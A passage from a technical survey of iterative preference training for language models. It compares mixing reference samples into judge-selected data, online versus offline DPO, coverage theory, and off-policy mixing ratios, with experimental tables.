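The last condition is easy to meet with text because there are finitely many answers below a given length, and a language model gives each some probability. When the best answers have zero probability, as can happen with a continuous range of outputs, the share of reference samples has to exceed a threshold that depends on how much of the reference distribution consists of answers nearly as good as the best.

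Zhao and colleagues show that, in both mixing regimes, the average exponential reward stays above its starting value if the reference is the starting model. This is weaker than the result without mixing, where the average rises every round. Ferbach and colleagues had already proved a version of the mixing result, but Zhao and colleagues' table of earlier results omits it.

The two-outcome example shows how much a given share of reference samples reduces the model's movement. The numbers below come from the update rule with very many candidates, a 3-to-1 judge, and a starting model that also serves as the reference.

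| Mixing share | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 75% | 96% | 100% |
| 10% | 24% | 64% | 83% | 87% |
| 20% | 22% | 54% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 18% | 30% | 35% | 37% |

A 20% share causes a loss of only three percentage points in the first round but 26 points after five rounds, so a short trial would make the mixing look almost harmless.

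It may seem odd that the trait reaches 73% when a fifth of every batch comes from a source where only 10% of answers have it. The explicit limit explains this. If $c$ is the average of $e^r$ in the final distribution, the limit is

$$p_*(y) = \frac{\alpha\, p_{\text{ref}}(y)}{1-(1-\alpha)\,e^{r(y)}/c}.$$

When reference answers make up 20% of each batch, new reference answers with the trait make up 2% of the batch and those without it make up 18%. Once the loop has settled, selection and mixing together shrink the older answers with the trait by 2.7% a round and those without it by 68%. Answers with the trait therefore accumulate to 73% of the batch even though fewer are added each round, and the other 27% lack the trait.

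A developer could get a similar trait share by stopping early, since three rounds without mixing give 75%. But if the judge gives a harmful answer a thousandth of the normal weight, three rounds of selection nearly eliminate it, whereas mixing adds it back every round at the rate it appears in the reference samples. Early stopping therefore looks better for removing answers, and mixing for keeping answers that the judge may be undervaluing.

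Zhao and colleagues also allow for judges who disagree. Each candidate's reward gets a random term, as though a different person had scored it, and with infinitely many candidates the answer's weight is the average of $e^{\text{score}}$ over that randomness. The loop therefore favors divisive answers over uncontroversial ones with the same average score, a consequence they don't discuss. Suppose everyone scores one answer 1, while half the judges score another answer 2 and the other half score it 0. Both average 1, but their weights are 2.72 and 4.19, so the loop favors the second answer by about 54% a round. They avoid this in their finite-$K$ results by assuming that the disagreement has the same distribution for every answer.

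### Small errors in the judge

Without mixing, the long-run result depends only on which answer is best, not on how much better it is. Suppose a model gives answers A and B half the time each, and A's reward is 0.01 higher. The loop eventually gives only A, but if the judge overrates B by 0.02, it eventually gives only B. Zhao and colleagues prove that an error of any given size can change the limit to one that shares no answers with the original, provided some answer comes close enough to the best. Text nearly always has such an answer, such as the best one in slightly different words.

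This instability concerns the limit, which can take many rounds to approach. With very many candidates, a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds of A by 1.01 each round, so A needs about 460 rounds to reach 99%. A typical preference pipeline runs for only a handful of rounds, so an error of that size has almost no effect. The errors that matter in practice are larger and consistent, like the difference in classifier confidence that skewed the image classes.

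Mixing turns the jump into a gradual change. When a fifth of the data comes from a reference that is half A and half B, the loop settles at 51% A under the correct judge and 49% A under the mistaken one. When the reference share is 1%, it settles at 71% and 29%. The loop is stable in both cases, meaning that a small enough error has a small effect, but a very small reference share doesn't provide much protection.

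For a finite number of candidates $K$ and a mixing share $\alpha$, Zhao and colleagues bound the share of answers that change over any number of rounds. If $\rho = K(1-\alpha)$ is below 1 and the judge's error never exceeds $\eta$, that share is at most $\eta\rho/(4(1-\rho))$. With two candidates, a 75% mixing share and an error of 0.1, the bound is 2.5%. They call the combination of improvement and stability "superalignment". The term overstates the result, since the improvement is in the judge's own reward and the stability covers only small errors.

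Larger errors are harder to correct. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) describes CIFAR-10 experiments in which an attacker made some of the picks to mislead the model. Adding real images moved the class proportions back toward the real ones, but a limited amount was not enough to defeat the attack. Similarly, in the two-outcome example, if the judge is wrong to prefer the trait, a 20% mixing share still leaves the trait in 73% of answers when it should appear in 10%.

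### Where the threshold comes from

The condition $\alpha > 1 - 1/K$ requires more than half the data to be reference samples when the judge compares two answers, more than three quarters when it compares four, and more than seven eighths when it compares eight. It comes from a worst-case argument about two versions of the model that differ on a fraction $d$ of their answers. If each version writes $K$ candidates, using the same random draws wherever they agree, the two sets of candidates differ with probability at most $Kd$, so the distributions of the judge's picks also differ by at most $Kd$. Mixing the same reference samples into both reduces the difference to at most $(1-\alpha)Kd$.

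If $(1-\alpha)K$ is below 1, any two versions move closer together every round, so they converge to the same limit wherever they start. For example, with two candidates and a 60% share of reference samples, the difference between the versions shrinks by at least a fifth each round.

This shows that a large enough share is sufficient, but not that a smaller share fails. There is good reason to doubt that smaller shares generally fail, because the threshold approaches 100% as $K$ grows, yet any positive share can be enough in the infinite-$K$ regime. Zhao and colleagues note this mismatch and list the behavior below the threshold as an open question.

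When there are only two outcomes and the reference contains both, the loop moves steadily toward a single stable trait share for any $K$ and any $\alpha$ above zero. This is because a higher share in one round always produces a higher share in the next, but with diminishing returns. For example, with two candidates and a judge that picks A over B 80% of the time, a 20% share of evenly split reference samples is well below the threshold, but the loop still settles at 83% A. Any failure to settle would have to come from competition among three or more outcomes, and nobody has yet shown an example in this model.

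The threshold in the general proof is a poor guide to how much to mix, because a share that high removes most of the judge's effect on the trait. With two candidates and the 3-to-1 judge, the trait rises from 10% to only 17% at a 50% mixing share, but to 59% at a 20% share, where the loop still converges.

### Mixing before or after the judge

Reference samples can also be added as candidates, so that the judge decides whether to keep them. Suppose the trait share has reached 50%, and one more round without mixing would raise it to 75%. If a fifth of the candidates are reference samples, the share among candidates falls to 42%, and selection then raises it to 68%. If the developer instead fills a fifth of the batch with reference samples after selection, the share ends at 62%.

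Over many rounds the gap grows. The table again comes from the update rule with very many candidates.

| Reference share | Long-run trait share, added before selection | Long-run trait share, added after selection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 87% |
| 20% | 89% | 73% |
| 50% | 64% | 37% |

Both loops alternate between mixing and selecting, and they settle into the same cycle. At a 20% share, mixing lowers the trait from 89% to 73%, and selection raises it back to 89%. The loops differ in whether the model trains on the output of selection or the output of mixing.

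The order matters much more for answers that the judge strongly rejects. Suppose 10% of reference answers are harmful and the judge gives them a thousandth of the normal weight. If reference samples are added after selection and make up a fifth of the training data, at least 2% of the data will be harmful. If the same samples enter as candidates, the share falls to about 0.002%. But a judge that wrongly rejects good answers will remove them just as thoroughly. Adding samples before selection therefore makes sense if the developer trusts the judge more than the reference, and adding them afterwards makes sense otherwise.

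Either way, reference samples can restore a trait that the model has lost, which selection alone cannot do. Selection multiplies existing probabilities, so a trait that has fallen to zero stays there however strongly the judge favors it. The reference samples only have to supply the first examples, which selection can then amplify. With a 20% share of reference samples added after selection, the trait returns at 2% in the first round and rises to 7%, 16%, 31% and 48% over the next four.

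Finite batches make this less dependable. If only one reference answer in a thousand has the trait, a batch with 200 reference samples has an 82% chance of containing none. A developer who knows which trait is missing would do better to add examples of it than to wait for them to appear by chance.

### When preferences change with the output

So far, the judge has wanted the same thing in every round. Wei and colleagues drop this assumption, citing experiments in which biased writing assistants changed their users' opinions. Their model represents a user's preferences as a list of weights $w$ on features of the output, such as topic or tone. An answer's reward is the sum of its features multiplied by those weights. After each round, the preferences move a fraction $\beta$ of the way toward the average features of the new model's output (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in DPO):

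$$w_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,w_t + \beta\,\bar{\varphi}(p_{t+1}),$$

where $\bar{\varphi}(p_{t+1})$ is that average.

Selection with fixed preferences at least leads to the answers that people liked best at the start, but if preferences change and there are no reference samples, the loop can end at any single answer. The model then gives only that answer, and users have come to want exactly that. An answer with a large enough initial lead in both the model's output and the users' preferences wins because of that lead alone. A developer can learn very little from a high reward at the end, because the loop has changed the users' preferences as well as the model.

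Wei and colleagues prove that, with enough reference samples, the loop ends at the same point wherever it starts. But at the judge strength in their experiments, the proof covers only mixtures with less than one selected sample in ten billion. Like the threshold for finite $K$, this limit reflects the method of proof more than the behavior of the loop.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, a model trained only on selected images went from generating about 10% airplanes to more than 95% in 20 rounds when users initially preferred airplanes. When users initially preferred cats, its output shifted toward cats. When 90% of the training data were real images, the classes stayed close to even under both initial preferences.

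These runs are weaker evidence about changing preferences than they may seem. The preferences moved only 1% of the way toward the output each round, so after 20 rounds the original preference still had 82% of the weight. Fixed preferences would have produced nearly the same collapse. The stable result was also nearly guaranteed, because airplanes would have made up only 19% of the training data even if every selected image had shown one.

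A more useful experiment tested what the reference samples should contain. The goal was to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks each at 8% or more of the output. Users initially preferred airplanes, and images of the four protected classes were expensive to collect. An even mix of all ten classes failed at a 50% mixing share, leaving the four classes between 5.9% and 7.7%. It succeeded at an 80% share but cost 65,600 units a round. Wei and colleagues then used an optimization procedure to choose both the mixing share and the classes in the reference set. The resulting mix met the goal with a 33% share and cost about 44,000 units, with the protected classes between 8.4% and 11.3%.

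The chosen reference set cost more per image but needed far fewer images, because a larger share of them showed what the judge was likely to eliminate. It also left two thirds of the data for selected output. Copying the starting distribution is therefore an inefficient way to protect a few specific things, although it doesn't require knowing what is at risk. These results all concern one model in isolation, and *When and How Human Curation Backfires* extends the analysis to models that train on each other's output.

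## Current samples compared with a fixed dataset

The loops in the last two sections generate new answers every round. Offline training uses a dataset fixed beforehand. It is the extreme case of training on outside samples, because after the first update none of the data comes from the current model.

Experiments in 2024 established that current samples usually give better results than a fixed dataset. The models were small by today's standards, but there is now little doubt about the basic finding. Researchers still disagree about the cause, which matters to anyone trying to get the same benefit with less compute.

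### The 2024 experiments

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) kept the usual offline losses but changed the source of the preference pairs. According to a survey, *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the current model generates two answers at each training step, and a separate language model picks the better one. The pair is then used in the DPO loss or a closely related one. In human evaluations on several tasks, Guo and colleagues found that this method beat both offline training and conventional reinforcement learning from human feedback, which fits a reward model to human judgments and then trains the language model to score well on it.

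A live judge labels answers that a fixed dataset doesn't contain, so an online run that uses one may win simply because it gets more information. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, removed that advantage. They used an 11-billion-parameter model as a substitute for human opinion and had it relabel every pair in four public preference datasets, which covered summaries, helpful answers, harmless answers and side-by-side chatbot comparisons. The offline runs trained directly on the relabeled pairs. The online runs used the same pairs to train a smaller judge, which then ranked the current model's new answers, so the judge learned only from the offline dataset.

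The runs on current samples and those on a fixed dataset both used IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes the gap between chosen and rejected answers toward a fixed size instead of widening it without limit. Most of the trained models had 770 million parameters. Tang and colleagues compared win rates at equal KL divergence from the starting model, so that neither method could score higher just by moving further from it.

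Win rates rose and then fell as the models began to exploit flaws in the judge or the dataset. At the same KL divergence, the online models generally had higher win rates than the offline models, and their best win rate was higher on all four tasks. The lead was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two tasks. The offline runs had an advantage in tuning, since their results pooled several learning rates, values of $\beta$ and run lengths, while the online runs used a single setting.

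Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, studied when fresh samples matter. They trained models toward two artificial goals, writing the shortest possible answer, which the starting model rarely did, and matching the average length in the dataset, which it did very often. Every update used 64 answers, but the model wrote between 64 and 256 at a time, and the data was staler when it wrote more at once.

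Fresher answers reduced length in fewer updates when the goal was brevity, but made almost no difference when the goal was average length, apart from some instability in the freshest runs. Online DPO also clearly beat offline DPO on the brevity task but only matched it on the average-length task. In a more realistic test with simulated human preferences, a 1.4-billion-parameter model scored higher with fresher answers.

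### Rival explanations

Tang and colleagues' result is puzzling because ranking new answers with a judge trained on the old pairs adds no new information about preferences. They tested several explanations.

The online model might do better because it sees a wider variety of answers. To check this, researchers saved every pair from an online run and trained a new model on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. Training on them in random order did little better than training on the ordinary offline dataset, except on the chatbot comparisons, where it came close to online training. Light shuffling did no harm, so the answers don't have to be perfectly current.

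Another possibility was that the answers in the fixed dataset were too poor. To test this, Tang and colleagues had a model that had completed online training write both answers in every pair, relabeled the pairs with the large judge, and trained offline for 20,000 steps, five times the usual number. The resulting model was only slightly better than the starting model and far worse than the model that wrote the data. The standard theory of offline training predicts that the trained model will be better than the one that wrote the data, so at least one of its assumptions must fail here.

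They also checked whether offline training produces bad judges. A model trained with DPO or IPO can judge a pair of answers by picking the one whose probability has increased more relative to the reference model. The offline models ranked 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, while the online models ranked slightly under 50% correctly but wrote better answers. Among the offline models, accuracy had little correlation with win rate. Ranking two given answers appears to be a different skill from writing a good one.

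Part of the reason is that a model can learn to separate the two answers without learning to write the better one. All the runs lowered the probability of the dataset's chosen answers, and the offline runs lowered it most. They widened the gap by lowering the probability of the rejected answers even further, which the loss permits. Online training is less prone to this failure because it keeps testing the answers the model currently writes.

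The loss explains only part of the gap. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with plain imitation of the better answer in each pair, online training still did better on two of three tasks. But with this simpler loss, the shuffled online data did about as well as online training, so variety explains more of the gap there. Larger models also narrowed the gap, but slowly. Going from 770 million to 11 billion parameters helped the shuffled data catch up on two of three tasks and helped the ordinary fixed dataset less.

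Keeping the data close to the starting model was the most effective change to the dataset. Training on pairs with at least one answer from the starting model worked better than training on pairs written entirely by later, stronger versions. Tang and colleagues suggest that such pairs resemble the first stage of an online run, when the starting model and the current model are still nearly the same. Samples from the starting model can therefore be useful early in training, even if they later limit the model's improvement.

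### A small example of coverage

In the shuffling experiment, coverage meant the set of answers that appear anywhere in the data. Theorists use the word more narrowly, to mean how well the model that generates the samples represents the ideal model's answers.

Suppose a model can answer a prompt with A or B. A's reward is 1 point higher, so the judge prefers it 73% of the time, but the starting model writes it only 1% of the time. With $\beta = 0.22$, the ideal model would write each answer about half the time. To find that model, training has to estimate the reward difference, and only pairs with one A and one B help with that. Of 1,000 pairs from the starting model, about 20 contain both answers. The estimate then has a typical error of 0.51, about half the true difference.

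Suppose the estimate is too low by exactly this much. The updated model still writes A 9% of the time, and about 160 of its next 1,000 pairs contain both answers. The table continues the calculation, assuming equally bad luck in the second round and using only each round's own pairs.

| Round | Share of A in the samples | Useful pairs out of 1,000 | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 20 | 0.51 |
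| 2 | 9% | 160 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 30% | 420 | 0.11 |

If all 3,000 pairs had come from the starting model, the error would be 0.29. Getting it down to 0.11 would take about 21,000 pairs.

An overestimate would also have worked. If the first estimate had been too high by 0.51, the model would have written A about 90% of the time, and its pairs would have been about as useful as at 9%. Both answers have to appear often enough for the judge to compare them, so pairs from a model that writes A 99% of the time provide as little information as pairs from one that writes it 1% of the time.

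### The convergence result

Kim and colleagues prove that this kind of improvement continues from round to round. They analyze plain iterative DPO with $n$ new pairs per round. Each update finds the model with the lowest DPO loss on the newest batch, always measured against the original reference model $\pi_0$. The models have the form

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)},$$

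where $\phi$ is a fixed list of features of the answer and training only adjusts the weights $\theta$. Theorists call this a linear softmax policy. The ideal model has weights $\theta^*$, and the error is the distance from $\theta$ to $\theta^*$.

The coverage number $C$ is the smallest number for which the variance of any combination of features in the ideal model's answers is at most $C$ times its variance in the sampler's answers. With two possible answers, the variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of A. In the example, $C$ starts at 25 and falls to 3.2 in the second round and 1.2 in the third.

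If the current model is within distance $r_k$ of the ideal, then with high probability the next one is within $r_{k+1}$, where

$$r_{k+1}^2 \approx \frac{A\,C(r_k)}{n}.$$

Here $C(r)$ is the worst coverage number of any model within distance $r$ of the ideal, and $A$ combines the other quantities, such as the number of features. If the batch is large enough for $r_{k+1}$ to be smaller than $r_k$, the next sampler has better coverage, and the same batch size then gives a smaller error. The distance shrinks by at least a constant factor each round until it reaches a floor set by the batch size.

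A learner that only gets pairs from the starting model never has this improvement. Kim and colleagues construct a case in which no method of any kind can avoid the cost. Many ideal models are possible, all of them nearly uniform over the answers, while the starting model puts almost all its probability on one or two answers. To reach an error of $\varepsilon$, the two approaches need roughly

$$n_{\text{offline}} \gtrsim \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{online}} \approx \max\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

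pairs in total, where $R$ is the largest distance the ideal model can have from the start and $C$ is the coverage number at that distance.

The main difference is in the factor that multiplies $C$, which is $1/\varepsilon^2$ offline and about $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ online. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these factors are 100 and 2.3. When $R$ is also included, with $C = 10{,}000$ and $R = 5$, the offline learner needs about 1,000,000 pairs and the online learner about 39,000. These figures leave out constants and some logarithms, so they are mainly useful for comparing how fast the two requirements grow.

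The online requirement still includes a term that grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ in the same example, the offline method needs 100 million pairs and the online method needs 250,000, and the term $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ now accounts for the online figure. The judge is noisy, and averaging out the noise takes many comparisons however good the samples are. Online training only prevents poor coverage from multiplying the number of comparisons. If the starting model already covers the ideal well ($C$ close to 1), the formulas show no online advantage, which fits what Tajwar and colleagues found when the goal was average length.

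Online training can't avoid the initial search for good answers either. If the starting model gives the best answer once in a million attempts, the first batches will probably contain no example of it for the model to learn from. An outside source that gives the answer more often can remove this obstacle. Kim and colleagues note that for a dataset written by another model, the lower bound depends on that model's coverage instead of the starting model's. A fixed dataset from a source with good coverage could therefore be more efficient than a loop that begins with a poor sampler.

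### What the theory assumes

The proof assumes that the batch size is above a threshold that grows with $C$, that the feature weights can represent the ideal model exactly, and that the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model with the true rewards. If the judge is mistaken, the loop converges to the judge's preferences instead. The proof also assumes that each update finds the exact minimum of the loss, which is possible with linear features but not with a neural network.

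These assumptions make it easy to miss a conflict with the earlier experiments. In the algorithm that Kim and colleagues analyze, each round's result depends only on the newest batch, so a fixed dataset generated by a nearly finished model should work about as well as the whole online run. But when Tang and colleagues tried almost exactly that, it failed badly.

A likely explanation is that the proof requires the ideal model's answers to vary in every feature that matters. A real model after long training writes mostly good answers, so its pairs rarely show what was wrong with the bad ones. A model starting from scratch on such pairs learns to rank good answers against each other but still writes bad ones, as in the 99% case of the two-answer example. The theory also doesn't account for the order of the data, which mattered a great deal in the shuffling experiment. Coverage is probably a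 large part of the online advantage, but real networks also seem to have trouble learning from answers they would not currently write.

Kim and colleagues also trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, with a larger reward model as the judge. The online version improved over five rounds of new pairs. The offline version made five passes over the pairs from the first round, but it leveled off early and got worse after the first pass. This is good evidence for collecting new samples, but it doesn't test the predicted saving in labels, because the online model received five times as many labeled pairs.

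### How the size of the gap varies

Their chat experiment gives a better sense of how much the algorithm matters. It started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and kept the prompts and reward model the same. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The starting model scored 32.0%.

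| Algorithm | Offline, final | Online, round 1 | Online, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (3 rounds) | 41.3% | 39.8% | 45.4% |
| Preference distillation (3 rounds) | 36.5% | 37.9% | 44.0% |
| REBEL (5 rounds) | 33.9% | 40.8% | 42.9% |

Preference distillation trains on the judge's estimated probability that one answer is better, and REBEL trains the model to match differences in reward. The final gap between online and offline training is 4 points for DPO, 8 for preference distillation and 9 for REBEL. Someone who tested only DPO could reasonably conclude that fixed data are good enough, since offline DPO got about 70% of the online improvement. Offline DPO was also ahead after the first round, so a short trial would have favored it.

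Fresh samples do not guarantee steady progress either. REBEL peaked at 43.8% in the third round and then declined. Kim and colleagues had predicted this decline because REBEL resets its reference model every round, which compounds the judge's influence until the model gives only the highest-scoring answer. When they subtracted the influence of earlier rounds from the reward, the score was still rising in the fifth round, when it reached 44.1%.

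Some papers have found little or no advantage for online training. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that an offline method, without careful tuning, achieved results comparable to PPO, a standard online reinforcement-learning algorithm. It also acknowledges that the method does not handle answers unlike those in its dataset, which could hurt it on complex tasks. Fresh samples would probably matter most on such tasks.

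The gains from feedback can also depend on how much stronger the judge is than the model that wrote the training text. Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, examined pipelines that first imitate answers from a weaker model, such as GPT-3.5, and then train on feedback from a stronger one, such as GPT-4. They attribute virtually all of the improvement in the feedback stage to this difference in strength. Training only to imitate GPT-4's answers worked better than the existing pipelines. They also found that the gains varied a lot with the base model, the judge and the method of evaluation. The study doesn't directly compare online and offline preference training, but it suggests that some reported gains from feedback reflect weak starting data.

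Tajwar and colleagues think that result supports their account. If the fixed data already contain plenty of answers that the judge rates highly, new samples add little. Two papers may therefore disagree about online training mainly because their starting models had to move different distances.

### Getting the benefit from fixed data

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* gives a different explanation for why a judge trained on the offline pairs helps. Iterative DPO trains a separate preference model as the judge, while offline DPO has to learn both the preferences and the writing in the same probabilities. The paper's experiments suggest that a separate model learns the preferences better from the same pairs. It came closer to the true preference probabilities and was better at picking the best and worst of up to 16 answers.

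When the researchers replaced the labels with random ones, the DPO-style model could memorize them but the separate model could not. A plausible reason is that the separate model outputs one score per answer through a small final layer, whereas DPO can fit a label by adjusting the probabilities of hundreds of tokens, including ones unrelated to quality.

Their method, DP3O, uses the separate preference model without writing any new answers. The preference model first estimates the probability $\hat p$ that each chosen answer really is better. Training then replaces DPO's implied target of 100% with

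$$q = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p,$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much weight the original label keeps. Suppose $\hat p$ is 60% and $\alpha = 0$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is lowest when the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one have grown by a factor of about 58. Ordinary DPO has no such stopping point and keeps rewarding a wider gap, even if the label was close to a coin flip. The cost is that the model inherits the preference model's mistakes.

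The main test used a 2.8-billion-parameter model and 4,700 dialogue prompts. Iterative DPO ran for three rounds, each on a third of the prompts, with eight new answers per prompt. The table gives average win rates according to a separate reward model that represents the true preferences. The researchers repeated the test with some of the training labels flipped.

| Method | No labels flipped | 30% flipped | 45% flipped | Training time |
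|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.67 hours |

With clean labels, DP3O closed half the gap between offline and iterative DPO, in 42% less time than iterative DPO. The paper calls DP3O and iterative DPO comparable, which seems generous for a difference of nearly five points. The separate preference model seems to account for about half of iterative DPO's advantage over offline DPO in this experiment. The rest presumably comes from the new answers, including the choice of the best and worst of eight.

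Fixed data were the safer choice when many preference labels were flipped. With 45% of labels flipped, the preference model had learned very little that was true, but iterative DPO still treated its rankings as certain. Iterative DPO's win rate was 19% after the first round and fell further in each of the next two. New samples let a model follow the preference model more closely, which made the results worse in this case. The offline methods did not improve much, but they avoided that collapse.

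On larger models, DP3O's gains over offline DPO were modest. On Mistral-7B, its length-corrected AlpacaEval score was 17.6%, compared with 15.1% for offline DPO. On Llama-3-8B, the scores were 19.3% and 18.2%. The paper also reports that DP3O roughly matched iterative DPO on Mistral-7B with about half the computing time. In the chat experiment by Kim and colleagues, however, preference distillation on fixed data scored almost five points below offline DPO. Their version used a different judge and dropped the original labels, so the results don't contradict each other, but distillation evidently doesn't reliably replace new samples.

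A more ambitious idea is to choose the fixed data so that coverage stops being a problem. Kim and colleagues prove that two rounds are enough, however poor the starting model's coverage, when half of each batch comes from a suitably designed fixed source and half from the current model. The design spreads the comparisons over all the features that could affect the reward. Computing the design requires going through every prompt and its possible answers, which is feasible for a short list of options but not for open-ended text.

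## How much off-policy data to mix in, and when

Kim and colleagues' designed source is impractical for open-ended text, but a developer can fill the same half of the batch with a public dataset. Li and Khashabi tested this with SimpleMix, which runs ordinary DPO on equal numbers of preference pairs from a public dataset and from the model itself.

### Half and half

The two starting models have 8 billion parameters each. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a fully trained assistant, while Tulu-3-8B-SFT has been trained only on example answers, without preference training. The outside pairs came from UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2, whose answers come from a few language models and from human annotators. For the on-policy pairs, the starting model wrote several answers to each prompt, and a reward model with 27 billion parameters picked the best and the worst. Every run used the same number of pairs, so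 the mixture could not do better just by having more data.

The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Training data | Tulu, UltraFeedback | Tulu, HelpSteer2 | Llama, UltraFeedback | Llama, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.5% | 8.5% | 24.4% | 24.4% |
| Off-policy only | 14.2% | 14.7% | 27.9% | 24.8% |
| On-policy only | 15.2% | 15.3% | 27.3% | 25.1% |
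| Half and half | 20.6% | 21.1% | 29.4% | 29.1% |

Neither source was clearly better, but the mixture beat both in all four settings. Its average lead over a single source was 4.5 points across both models. The paper's headline gain of 6.03 points is the average for Tulu alone. With UltraFeedback, the mixture's average lead on eight other benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense, was about 1 point.

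All the on-policy answers in SimpleMix came from the starting model, so it is a one-round method. The experiments don't show what happens if a developer keeps the same mixture for five rounds.

Li and Khashabi attribute the gain to the two sources helping with different tasks. They sorted AlpacaEval's 805 prompts into 16 categories. For Llama, on-policy training beat off-policy training by 5.7 points on math and 7.0 on coding, but lost by 2.9 points on creative writing and 3.3 on personal recommendations. Differences in answer length did not explain these gaps. The pattern makes sense if math and code training mostly corrects a model's own mistakes, while open-ended tasks benefit from approaches the model would not have tried. But the categories average only about 50 prompts each, so chance alone could produce gaps of this size.

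Li and Khashabi also varied the ratio of on-policy to off-policy pairs while keeping the total number of pairs fixed. Equal shares worked best for both models. They note that Ball and colleagues found the same in 2023 for conventional reinforcement-learning tasks. But the theory gives no reason to prefer an equal split, and the best ratio presumably depends on how good the two sources are.

### Variety without a loss of quality

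UltraFeedback's answers come from 17 models, so their benefit might come only from variety. If so, a developer could get the same benefit more easily by making one model's answers more varied. Li and Khashabi tried this with Llama, training on the best and worst of four answers per prompt. Raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 3 lowered the win rate from 26.9% to 26.2%. Asking the model for a different kind of answer each time gave 21.4%, which is worse than no training. Both methods produced more varied answers, but those answers got lower reward-model scores. Outside answers seem to help because they are both good and different from the model's own.

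Li and Khashabi found that filtering off-policy data before mixing it in can improve results. They compared four ways of choosing a subset of UltraFeedback: the highest total reward, the highest probability under the starting model, the largest reward gap within a pair, and the least similar answers within a pair. Total reward worked best for subsets of 10% to 40% of the dataset, but not at 50%. Combining the best 40% with an equal number of on-policy pairs gave a higher win rate than mixing in unfiltered pairs.

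Pan and colleagues explain why quality matters mainly on the chosen side. In their formula for the ideal DPO model, an answer gains more probability the more common it is among chosen answers than rejected ones. Suppose a model gives a good, a mediocre and a bad answer equally often, and $\beta = 1$. The table shows how often the ideal model gives the good answer after training on different data.

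| Chosen answers (good / mediocre / bad) | Rejected 10% / 10% / 80% | Rejected 10% / 80% / 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% / 9% / 1% | 91% | 98% |
| 50% / 40% / 10% | 55% | 77% |

The rejected answers make little difference when nearly all the chosen answers are good. They matter more when the chosen answers vary in quality, but even the better set of rejected answers can't make up for the bad ones among the chosen.

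Pan and colleagues tested this on the same Tulu model, with five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt ranked by the reward model that Li and Khashabi used. When they always chose the best answer, AlpacaEval win rates stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%, no matter which other answer they rejected. When they always rejected the worst answer, improving the chosen answer from fourth-best to best raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. In another test, widening the reward gap within each pair while keeping the chosen answers the same added only about 1 point.

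They then added on-policy answers. For a tenth or a fifth of the prompts, the starting model wrote eight answers, and the best of these went into the preference pair, mainly as the rejected answer. With the best chosen answers, a 10% share raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, and a 20% share raised it to 39.2%. With mediocre chosen answers, the same shares raised it only from 25.8% to 27.7% and 27.4%. The real gain there may be even smaller, because the 25.8% baseline appears to come from slightly worse chosen answers. A small on-policy share therefore improved on good outside data but did not make up for poor data. With the best chosen answers and a 10% share, accuracy on grade-school math also rose from 80.8% to 82.2%, but the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 58.6% to 56.7%.

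This gain of 4.9 points is larger than any difference Pan and colleagues got by changing how bad the rejected answers were. Who wrote the rejected answer seems to matter more than its quality, probably because an answer the model would write exposes one of its own mistakes. They did not test on-policy shares above 20%, citing reports that too much on-policy data makes training unstable, so their results don't conflict with Li and Khashabi's preference for one half.

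### Which source to use first

A developer can also use the two sources in turn. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested every order of on-policy and off-policy data over two rounds of DPO. The off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback, and in each on-policy round the current model wrote two new answers per prompt. PairRM, a ranking model with 0.4 billion parameters, judged all the pairs.

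They started from three models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already been through preference training. Zephyr (7 billion parameters) and Phi-2 (2.7 billion) had been trained only on example conversations after pretraining. The table again shows length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates.

| Data used | Llama-3 | Zephyr | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Off-policy | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
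| On-policy | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

In the first round, Llama-3 gained 9.5 points from training on its own answers and 3.1 from UltraFeedback. Zephyr gained 5.6 points from its own answers and 12.7 from UltraFeedback. Zephyr did best when trained on UltraFeedback first and its own answers second, finishing 14 points above the version trained on its own answers both times. Phi-2's score fell in two of its three on-policy rounds, but the changes were small. With 805 prompts, chance alone moves a score near 5% by about 0.8 points.

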